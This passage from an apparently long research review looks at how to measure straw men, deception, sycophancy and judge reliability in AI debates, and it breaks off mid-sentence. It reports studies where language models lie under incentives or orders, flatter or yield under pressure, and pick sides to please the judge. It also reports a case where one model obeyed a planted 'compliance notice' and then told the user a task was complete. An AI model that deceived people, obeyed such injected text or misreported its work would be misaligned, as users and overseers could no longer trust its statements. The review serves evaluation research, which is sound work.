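Of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested, only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to give in and four worse at discriminating, while stronger wording made little difference. Telling the models to change an answer only for verifiable reasons mostly affected how readily they gave in, and improved discrimination in only one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that training or prompting a model to flatter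 less can make it less responsive to new information in general.

The test has a weakness that matters for debates. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, so it may yield more often on those questions without recognising that the user is right. Basta and colleagues accept that d′ isn't direct evidence of such recognition.

A tester can better distinguish concessions to good arguments from concessions to pressure by having debater B raise different objections to the same speech by debater A. For example, B could correctly object that A left out two studies that found more errors, or falsely object that A's five studies all took place on wards without electronic records, which A can check. B makes each objection once plainly and once with pressure, such as by adding that every expert already knows this, which gives four versions. Suppose A grants the correct objection 70%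 of the time either way, but grants the false one 10% of the time when B makes it plainly and 45% of the time under pressure. The extra 35 percentage points are concessions to pressure. In a fifth version, B only asks A to check its speech again, which shows how often A changes its mind without hearing an objection.

When nobody can say in advance which points are sound, the tester can check whether the debater's confidence changed by a reasonable amount. *BASIL* (2025) does this for conversations with users by comparing the change in a model's confidence with the change that the evidence justifies under Bayes' rule. Suppose A gives alerts a 60% chance of helping and says that a new result is twice as likely if they don't help as if they do. Its odds should fall from 3:2 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. If A drops to 20% after an angry speech by B, it has conceded more than its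 own assessment of the evidence supports.

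## Telling deception from error and from assigned advocacy

When debater B wrongly says that debater A "claims alerts work on every ward", B may have misread A, may be following an instruction to argue one side, or may be trying to mislead the judge. The sentence is the same in each case, so the tester has to change the model's side, reward or audience and compare what it says.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, define deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to hide or invent facts so that someone believes something the model considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a stick insect causes false beliefs in observers without any strategy. It suggests looking for statements that the model knows to be untrue and leaving intent aside. That is a more realistic aim for debates too, because nobody can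 observe a model's intentions directly.

Whether a straw man is deceptive depends on what B knows about A's speech, not on what B believes about alerts. B could sincerely think alerts are harmful and still lie about what A said, or argue for a side it rejects and still report A's speech accurately.

### A procedure for separating the explanations

The following procedure is a proposal for model debates. Each step has a precedent in other research.

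1. Ask neutrally. Give A's speech to fresh copies of B's model, with no side to defend, and ask on which wards A says alerts help. Repeat the question in different words. If the copies often get it wrong, B probably misread A.
2. Record the model's own opinion of alerts before the debate, again with repeated and reworded questions.
3. Mark whether each error helps the speaker, helps the opponent or does neither.
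4. Swap the sides. If B's errors now make the case against alerts look weak, they follow the assigned side. If they still make the case for alerts look weak, the model's own opinion or a quirk of the topic is a likelier cause.
5. Remove the incentive. Ask for the same restatements with no winner and an instruction to inform the judge.
6. Change what the judge knows. In some runs, tell B that the judge has A's speech open beside B's reply. A plain misreading should survive this, but a distortion meant to mislead has less point.

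Private notes can provide more direct evidence of deception. If B wrote "A limits this to electronic wards, but I'll say every ward", it is no longer plausible that B misread A. However, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns in its grading rules against counting a deceptive plan as deception when the model considered it and dropped it, and against treating every mismatch between reasoning and answer as deception.

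B's later explanation of why it wrote "every ward" is much weaker evidence, because B could make up a motive when asked. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models named a choice anyway, and their answers were spread across the ten options.

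The neutral question in step 1 is more reliable because A's words are in the transcript. When Shkolnikov's prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. But a correct neutral answer shows only that the model can interpret A correctly, not that B did so when it wrote its speech.

Shkolnikov also provides the precedent for step 6, in a simulation of insider trading. A model playing a trader had to tell its manager whether it had received inside information. It favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 for Qwen 3.6 27B. These figures are averages over different question wordings, and the wording had a large effect. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A tester who tries step 6 should therefore use several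 wordings.

### Twelve errors in 100 attributions

Suppose two debaters each make 100 attributions and get 12 wrong, so both have an attribution accuracy of 88%. All the first debater's errors make its opponent easier to attack. Six of the second debater's errors do the same, but the other six make its opponent's case look stronger than it was.

If errors were equally likely to help or hurt the speaker, all 12 would help only once in 4,096 times. The first debater's errors are therefore probably biased, but not necessarily because it is trying to deceive. People and models that shorten a text often drop words such as "probably", which makes the original claim easier to refute. Suppose a neutral summariser's errors also hurt the person summarised 80% of the time. The chance of 12 out of 12 would then be about 7%, so that result would be only weak evidence of deception. For this reason, the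 debater's errors should be compared with those of a neutral copy rather than with even odds.

The errors also have to be independent. If the first debater made four distortions and repeated each three times, they count as only four errors. If each error were equally likely to favor either side, all four would favor a given side one time in 16.

The even split is what ordinary misreading would produce, but it doesn't prove that the second debater is honest. With so few errors, a moderate bias is easy to miss. If 70% of a debater's errors favoured it in the long run, about 12% of samples of 12 errors would still contain six or fewer favourable ones. The six errors that help the debater could also be serious and the other six trivial.

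The other steps narrow down the explanation for the one-sided errors:

| Result for the first debater | What it supports | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral copies restate 11 of the 12 passages correctly | The model can understand the passages | That it had understood them when it wrote the speech |
| With the sides swapped, the errors favour the new side | The assigned side causes the tilt | That the model noticed the errors |
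| With no winner, the errors fall from 12 to 2 | The role or the incentive contributes | That the model set out to mislead |
| With A's speech in front of the judge, the errors fall from 12 to 4 | The chance of misleading the judge may matter | That the model wasn't simply more careful because someone could check |

If all four results came out this way, it would be reasonable to conclude that B knowingly misreported A because it was trying to win. But the tester told B to win, so it would be a mistake to conclude that B has its own goal to deceive. Shkolnikov calls this mistake emergence misattribution, which means treating a goal supplied by the prompt or the training data as one the model developed independently.

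### A published test of error direction

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models with logic puzzles about who can contact whom. The model gets a list of facts, such as that Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carl, and has to answer whether Ann can reach Carl. The correct answer is yes in half the puzzles and no in the other half, where a link in the chain is missing.

Two scores describe the errors. The intention score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones. A model that gets 90% of the complete chains and 60% of the broken ones right scores about 0.41. Equal accuracy gives a score of zero. Reversed versions of the questions cancel out any general preference for the word "yes". The behaviour score is how often the model gets a long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a simpler question about it in the same conversation.

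| | Rarely contradicts its simpler answer | Often contradicts its simpler answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall evenly | Truthfulness | Guessing |
| Errors lean one way | Consistent false belief | Possible deception |

Wu and colleagues say that neither score is enough alone, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder.

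Shkolnikov objects that a model may simply be worse at detecting missing links than complete chains, which would produce one-sided errors without any motive. The simple question may also be easier to answer, and it comes later, so the answer to it doesn't establish what the model believed earlier. Nor does anything in the puzzles show what the model would gain by misleading anyone. These objections seem right, and limited ability would also make both scores rise with difficulty. In debates the gain is obvious, because a distorted restatement can help the speaker win, but their weakness is that the tester supplied the motive.

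### Why "assigned the wrong answer" isn't lying

Many debate experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. This is convenient because the researchers know which answer is correct, but a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. A debater may sincerely accept the wrong answer assigned to it, and its opponent may defend the right answer without believing it. A win for the wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a dishonest debater beat an honest one.

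*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) therefore measured beliefs first. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each question five times and counted a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

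The models debated these questions in three turns of about 200 words each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same debater on the same question, it usually rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments also attacked the opponent somewhat more.

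The 2025 study suggests that lying takes effort and may lead to more elaborate arguments, but notes that this explanation comes from research on people. A simpler explanation for the persuasiveness result is that some sides are easier to defend. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its repeated verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the four models and the judge mostly agreed about the dilemmas, a model that argued for its own view would often be defending the side the judge already favoured. To separate the effect of belief from the strength of the side, a tester could pick questions on which two models disagree and have both argue for the same answer.

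The result is also not direct evidence about straw men, because nobody counted how often the debaters misreported each other. Their instructions made winning the primary objective and forbade them to concede. A tester could reuse the belief measurements and count false attributions separately for speeches that agreed with the debater's belief and speeches that went against it.

Choosing a side doesn't reveal a belief either. Before some debates, the models could pick which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that was written to conflict with their earlier answers. They often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description.

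### Checking knowledge before counting a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which applies the neutral question to customer service. A model reads a company's policy and a customer's record and says, for example, whether the customer is entitled to a refund. Only if it answers correctly do its later denials count as lies. It then talks to a simulated customer under one of three conditions:

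- an honest control with no conflicting incentive
- a private business incentive to deny the claim, with no instruction to lie
- an explicit instruction to deny the claim and give a false explanation

The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, from airline refunds to debt collection. The customer is owed something in 64 of them, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. A judge model must quote the exact false claim, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the conversation.

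Across 18 models, the average rate of deception was about 24% to 25% with only the incentive and 69% with the instruction. The averages hide large differences, as these results with the least trusting customers show:

| Model | Incentive only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

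Gemini 2.5 Flash lied mostly when told to, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied without being told to when lying was useful. A debate prompt such as "make your opponent look unreasonable" would measure something closer to lying on instruction, so a tester who wants to know how a model behaves by default should tell it only to win. The difference in lying rates may overstate the effect of the instruction to lie, because the prompt containing it also included a deceptive role and worked examples.

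The design is easy to apply to debates. The tester would first check that B can identify which wards A's claim covers, then count a false restatement as deception only if B passed. In some cases A should actually claim that alerts work on every ward, as a counterpart to the benchmark's correct refusals. The check covers only the fact it tests, so it wouldn't show whether B also knew that a study it cited was badly designed.

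### Conditions that increase deception

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, compared matched versions of 1,532 tasks in 28 professional settings. One version was neutral, and the other added one of four conditions. Each has an equivalent in debates:

| Condition | Possible version in a debate |
|---|---|
| Pressure, or a threatened loss | The loser will be replaced |
| Incentive, or a promised gain | The winner gets a higher rating |
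| Opportunity, or weak checking | The judge can't reread A's speech |
| Conflict between goals | B must be accurate and must also win |

The added conditions raised the rate of deception by an average of 41.6 percentage points across nine models and three kinds of task. Models with low neutral rates could still deceive often under these conditions. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%. On tasks that involved reporting tool results, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest effect on all but the two DeepSeek models.

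The prompts gave the agents the relevant facts, so ignorance is a less likely explanation. The judge model agreed with the human majority in 97 of 100 sampled cases. Misreading could still explain some of the results on long tasks, where an agent has to track corrections to earlier records. Four models had deception rates between 50% and 59% on those tasks even in the neutral version.

Stronger inducements didn't always produce more deception. When the researchers added pressure, conflict and opportunity to an incentive, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, so the combination may have looked like an obvious attempt at manipulation. The test covered only one model and one order of conditions. A debate tester should still add conditions one at a time and count refusals separately,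 because a refusal isn't a faithful account of the opponent's argument.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), orders from an apparent authority account for the largest number of deceptive cases in most models. The categories differ in size, so these counts don't show that authority has the strongest effect.

### Opinions that show in advice but not in advocacy

A model's own opinion may be a larger problem when nobody has assigned it a side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions about policy, morals, etiquette, software and the authority of AI. They first made each model choose a side six times. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for each side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, and to advise a user who faced the decision.

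Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the replying model had chosen. Suppose a model favours dosing alerts, and its reply scores +3 when the user leans towards alerts and +1 when the user leans against them. The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's opinion, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's.

When the models argued an assigned side, the request had an influence of 3.87 out of a possible 4, and their own opinions had almost none. So if B distorts A's case while arguing against alerts, B's assigned role is a more likely cause than a private dislike of alerts. The models also presented the assigned view as their own in 99% of these speeches, so the tester can't infer from "I firmly believe that alerts fail" what the model would say without an assigned side.

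The models' opinions had more influence when they discussed a question with a user. They one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when they had chosen the opposite side and in 16% when they had chosen the same side. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

A balanced reply doesn't show that a model has no opinion. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

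Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models with downloadable weights. A simple classifier could identify each model's chosen side from this activity, even when the model was arguing the opposite side. Changing the activity reversed the replies to users in two of the three models but left the assigned speeches almost unchanged. The opinion therefore seems to be present during a debate without affecting which side the model argues. "Opinion" here means the side a model picks when forced to choose, and the researchers don't claim that it is a belief.

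This matters for the neutral copies in the procedure, because a request such as "help me think through A's case" is much more likely to bring the model's opinion into the answer than a question such as "Which wards does A say alerts help on?"

### What an advocate may leave out

Even a debater that knowingly omits something may not be deceiving anyone. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to act for a principal, the person who gave them the task, when dealing with people whose interests differ from the principal's. For example, an agent negotiating a rent shouldn't reveal the most its principal can pay. The agent may withhold private facts that the task doesn't require, but it may not make false statements, and it must still disclose whatever law or safety requires.

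After training, another model could recover only 5.6% of the private information from Llama-3.1-8B's replies, down from 37.0%, and the agent was no less useful. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to lie instead. They sampled 500 replies from each original and trained model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%. The rates were similar before and after training. Withholding and lying can therefore be separated in practice, at least in these negotiations. The researchers leave open where acceptable ambiguity ends and deception begins.

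Definitions of deception differ on which omissions count. The definition by Wu and colleagues includes concealing facts, while the rules in *Confidently Deceptive* exempt irrelevant omissions, the protection of private information and open refusals to answer. In one case from *AgentDecept*, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to include all the recommended songs. The model obeyed a supposed compliance notice to exclude some of them, then deceived the user by reporting the task as complete without mentioning the exclusion.

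Much of the disagreement depends on whom the agent withholds information from. A landlord has no right to know a tenant's budget, but in the song example the agent was working for the user. A debate judge resembles that user, because the debate exists to inform the judge. But the judge knows that each debater has been told to argue one side, and that the opponent can supply what a debater leaves out.

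It seems reasonable to let A cite only its five favourable studies if the rules allow one-sided advocacy and B can see the same 12. If the judge asks whether A knows of any unfavourable studies, A could openly decline to answer and refer the judge to B, but answering "no" would be a lie if A had read them. The same distinction between withholding and lying applies to weak men. B may use its limited words to attack A's weakest argument, but adding "that is all my opponent has" would be a false statement about A.

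## How far human and automatic judges can be trusted

Letting debaters argue one side makes sense only if the judge can recognise a distorted account of the opponent. In the dosing debate, the judge could check A's speech and see that A never said "every ward". Judges often don't check without help, and a program that scores debates in their place may not either.

### Do people discount manipulative arguments?

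The detective-story study by Liu and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test. In each debate, two models accused different suspects before a judge who hadn't read the story. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. The researchers began with one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

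- anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information received
- verbosity, or mistaking length for quality
- jargon, or mistaking technical language for expertise
- overlooking fallacies, including straw men

They did this for both the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, which gave 68 debates, four of them unaltered. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

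The average shift towards the manipulative side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative and how often they did so when the opponent was. For example, rates of 60% and 42.8% would give a shift of 8.6 points.

The estimated effect of fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate also covers seven fallacies together, so the study does not isolate the effect of straw men.

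Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the manipulation. In a live debate, A could reply, "I said wards with electronic records." But the researchers told the models which tricks to use, and a model trained to win might find better ones.

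After giving their verdicts, only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side had chosen it as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. People who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased, so this difference doesn't show that warning judges would protect them.

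### When straw men persuade

Experiments on people suggest that straw men work best on readers who aren't paying close attention. Bizer and colleagues (2009) asked participants to choose between two fictitious candidates, one of whom used a straw man in some versions. Some participants thought the election was in their own state, and others thought it was in a distant one. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, reports that the straw man had no effect across the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was far away, but made no difference when they thought it was in their own state. It also worked better on people who like to form opinions quickly.

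This fits Oswald and Lewiński's explanation of why straw men go unnoticed. To recognise one, people have to attend to the original words, and they stop examining an argument when the issue no longer seems worth the effort. A paid judge with no interest in dosing alerts probably reads less closely, like a voter reading about a distant election.

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that readers accept a straw man more easily when it attacks one of the speaker's arguments rather than the speaker's overall position. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), straw men are also more effective if they stay close to the original language and avoid connecting words such as "since". Testers who use only crude exaggerations of the opponent's conclusion may therefore overestimate how well judges detect straw men.

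Younis ran three further experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read short exchanges about which of two charities to support. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it, then argued for the other charity. This argument was the same in every version. The accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words.

Misrepresentation lowered ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness by 0.35 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the reply's reasonableness by 0.67 to 0.74 points. But it had no significant effect on how persuasive people found the speaker or which charity they would choose. People also did not trust a speaker significantly more after an accurate restatement than after no restatement.

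So a judge might find B's reply unreasonable and still be just as persuaded by it. If the tester asks only who won, the answer may not show that reaction, so it seems sensible to ask separately whether each debater described the other fairly. The restatements in these exchanges were also easy to check, because the original words were only a few lines above. I expect fewer readers would notice a distortion in a long transcript.

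### When debate improved verdicts

Reading a debate can still help people judge more accurately, since Carro and colleagues measured a 16-point rise in judges' accuracy. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps to explain why their accuracy started below chance. The debates corrected many of these mistakes, but the judges' final accuracy was only 7.6 points above chance.

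Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of these groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of model judges. In discussions among similar judges, those who began in the minority often gave up a right answer, and did so more often than they corrected a wrong one. A tester who uses a panel should therefore record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

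These results are compatible with those of the detective-story study. Carro and colleagues compared verdicts before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation. A judge could learn from a debate but learn less because of a straw man. The tasks were too different for one effect to be subtracted from the other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows more precisely when a model judge benefits. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives the gain from adding the critic, measured in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns come from a review of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often it had checked the solution itself.

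| Debater | Judge | Gain from critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. The critic in those pairings was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so five pairings can't show which problem mattered more.

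Checking an attribution is usually easier than checking a program. A judge who writes "B points out that alerts don't work on every ward" has only summarised B's claim, and would have to look up A's speech to find that A never disagreed. A tester could require the judge to quote A's words before accepting B's account of them, though nobody appears to have measured how much this helps.

Removing the rebuttals left these judges' verdicts unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. Omitting rebuttals could save a lot of computing time on programming problems, but it would be risky in a debate about dosing alerts, because the rebuttal is where A can correct B's misquotation.

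### Why argument quality is hard to score

A single score for argument quality combines logic, relevance, evidence and style. B's attack on "every ward" would score well on logic, evidence and style, but it is irrelevant to what A said, so B's overall score depends on how much weight the scorer gives to relevance. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that alerts fail to reduce errors.

People agree more about the parts of an argument than about who won. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had five professional annotators read 51 debates. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 on criteria such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had addressed counterarguments, but only 0.41 on who won.

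Four models from 2025 or earlier judged the same debates. People's choice of winner matched their own total argument scores 73% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the models. So a model could rate A's arguments higher and still declare B the winner. Asking a model for scores on separate criteria as well as a winner at least makes such contradictions visible. People also called 24% of the debates draws, while no model did so in more than 4%.

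*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human judges on a larger scale, using 631 speeches of about 600 words. Some speeches were by expert human debaters and others by older automatic systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did, but generally gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. With a pass mark of 3, people and a model could therefore produce quite different pass rates even if they rank the speeches in nearly the same order.

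The study also provides little evidence about straw men, because opening speeches have no earlier speech to misrepresent. A model that scores opening speeches as people do might still miss every false attribution in a rebuttal.

### Token probabilities as a sign of quality

Another approach is to look at how confidently a model generates its argument. Language models write one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assign a probability to each. *The Confident Liar* compares these probabilities with scores from a model judge. In its experiment, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for the score an essay should get and another criticised the argument. GPT-5-mini rated both from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and using evidence. If it flagged a severe failure, such as invented evidence, the total score became zero.

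Higher token probabilities were only weakly correlated with better ratings. The average correlation was 0.335 for the first speaker and 0.177 for the critic. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because each is based on the best result from many ways of summarising the probabilities.

The probabilities were more useful for finding severe failures. Given one response with such a failure and one without, comparing their probabilities would identify the one with the failure about 80% of the time for the first speaker and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% by chance.

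The researchers also plan to test whether either signal predicts a correct final answer, but they report results only for essay scoring. The weak result for the critic is discouraging for detecting straw men, since the critic is the one who restates someone else's case. A simple sentence such as "alerts work on every ward" may also be easier for a model to predict than A's qualified version, so a distortion could look more confident than a faithful restatement.

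### Measuring how often a false case wins

When the correct answer is known, a tester can count how often the wrong side wins instead of rating the arguments. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, call this the persuasion override rate (POR). They used questions that attract common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third chose between them.

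A second measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR), gives more weight to mistakes the judge is sure about:

- POR = number of wrong verdicts ÷ number of verdicts
- CW-POR = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

The confidence in each verdict is the judge's own rating out of 5, written as a fraction, multiplied by the probability the judge assigns to its preferred answer when the two answers are compared directly. In Agarwal and Khanna's example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

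Suppose a judge reads four debates and makes that mistake in the last one:

| Debate | Verdict | Rating | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5/5 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Right | 3/5 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 3 | Right | 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 4 | Wrong | 4/5 | 0.92 | 0.736 |

The POR is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. The confidences add up to 2.346, so the CW-POR is 0.736 ÷ 2.346, or about 31%. If the judge had instead been wrong only in the third debate, with the same confidences, the POR would still be 25% but the CW-POR would be about 10%.

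If a judge has the same confidence in every verdict, the confidence cancels out and CW-POR equals POR. A judge who is always certain then gets the same score as one who is always hesitant, provided they make the same number of mistakes. The tester should therefore report average confidence alongside CW-POR.

"Override" is also too strong a word, because the judge might have chosen the misconception even without reading any argument. Only the false side was allowed to be persuasive, so the rate reflects both the persuasive style and the difficulty of the question. The five models were small by current standards, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

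Both problems are easy to fix in a test of straw men. The tester runs the same debates with a faithful and a distorted restatement, then compares the override rates. If the wrong side wins 20% of debates with the faithful version and 28% with the distorted one, only the extra eight points are evidence that the straw man misled the judge.

### Why persuasion scores disagree

Existing persuasion scores often disagree, so any one of them may not reliably identify the debaters most likely to mislead a judge. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published methods on the same 15 models. The tasks ranged from writing a persuasive paragraph to talking a simulated person into donating money.

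Seven different models came first on at least one method, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation across the eight reliable methods was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five models accessed through their providers, which were the most capable, it was zero. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because most methods gave similar rankings on both halves of their test items.

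Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some tasks. Excluding refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. Other models refused less openly. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

A low persuasion score can therefore mean that a model argues badly or that it declines to mislead. Before judging a debater's skill, the tester should check whether it defended its assigned side. The type of task also mattered. Methods based on rational persuasion agreed with each other at 0.56, while those based on manipulation hardly agreed. A score from one kind of task is therefore poor evidence of how well a model could pass off a straw man.

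### Swapping the speaking order

Judges may favour a side because of when it speaks. In the detective-story study, people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order, so the difference may be partly because two of the stories were easier. The models that de Wynter and Yuan tested chose the second speaker 62% of the time. That speaker was often a model debating a person, so the judges may have been favouring model-written text rather than the second speaker.

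Swapping the order of the speeches in the same debate avoids both problems. The tester can do this if the debaters wrote each round simultaneously, as in the debates of Carro and colleagues. If B was answering a speech by A, the swapped transcript would not make sense, so the tester has to run a new debate with B speaking first.

Suppose a model judge reads 100 debates in both orders. It picks the same debater both times in 80 of them, whoever speaks first in 15, and whoever speaks second in 5. The 20 inconsistent pairs of verdicts are best counted as ties. Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance, so the judge should also read a sample of the debates twice in the same order. With human judges, different people need to read the two versions of each debate.

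Randomising the order is cheaper and stops position from favouring one debater on average. However, it doesn't show which individual verdicts depended on position.

### Equalising length

Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect in the detective-story study, at 11.1 points, but this effect wasn't significant on its own. Agarwal and Khanna found that most of their judges were least likely to make confident mistakes when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Longer answers made some judges worse but had little effect on others.

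A word limit, though the obvious remedy, can change what the test measures. The methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared included a debate in which one of three models argued for a wrong answer. Limiting each message to 512 tokens made the results less reliable, and the rankings with and without the limit had a correlation of only 0.21.

Tight word limits also penalise accurate restatement. B needs five words for "alerts work on every ward" but many more to include A's hedge and the point about other wards. The tester could set a separate allowance for describing the opponent's argument, so that a fair description doesn't use up the space for a reply. The tester could also try two limits and check whether the verdicts change.

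### Changing the style but not the content

Liu and colleagues used separate plans for what a debater should argue and how it should sound. Separating content from style in this way is also useful for testing how sensitive a scorer is to style. The tester lists the claims and evidence in B's speech, has a model rewrite the speech in a more polished style, and checks that the new version contains the same claims and evidence. If the new version scores higher, the scorer is rewarding style.

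For straw men, the tester should also do the reverse by changing one attribution and leaving the style alone. Combining the two changes gives four versions of B's speech, shown here with invented scores out of 10:

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful account of A | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| "Alerts work on every ward" | 5.5 | 7.0 |

This scorer takes off half a point for the straw man but adds a point and a half for polish, so the polished straw man scores higher than the plain, faithful speech. A test with only one style would have shown that the scorer penalises distortion, but not how easily a debater can offset the penalty with polish.

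### Comparing the scorer with several people

A single human rater is a poor standard because people disagree. Sternlicht and colleagues measured how well pairs of people agreed, then replaced one person in each pair with a model and measured again. If agreement stays about the same, the model is roughly as good as another human rater. They also compared the models with the average of all 15 ratings, which reduces the influence of any one rater's taste.

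The choice of measure can change which model looks like the better judge. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual people better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B did, apparently because its scores were spread more like theirs. But the larger model's ranking of the speeches was closer to the ranking by average human score. A tester who wants to rank debaters should look at the order, while one who wants to use a pass mark also needs the model's scores to match people's scores.

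A scorer's agreement with human raters is useful only if the raters have checked what they are judging. Most participants in the detective-story study failed to identify the manipulative side, so a scorer trained or chosen to match their verdicts could miss the same manipulation. For misrepresentation, the human raters should compare each attribution with the transcript before they score the speech. The test should also include planted distortions, because a scorer and all the human raters can agree and still miss the same straw man.

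## Using the measures as rules, prompts and rewards

Judges miss many distortions, so it would help if debaters produced fewer. A tester can try instructing the debaters, adding procedural rules, letting each side correct the other, or training models with rewards. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but mostly measured whether the final answer or verdict was right. None appears to have counted how often debaters misreported each other, so the evidence about straw men is indirect.

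### Asking for the opponent's strongest point

The closest thing to a tested steelman instruction is the prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Two models check a third model's response to a task. One defends the view that the response contains an error, the other defends the view that it doesn't, and a judge decides. The prompt describes the aim as collaborative truth-seeking. Before each speech, the debater has to do the following in private:

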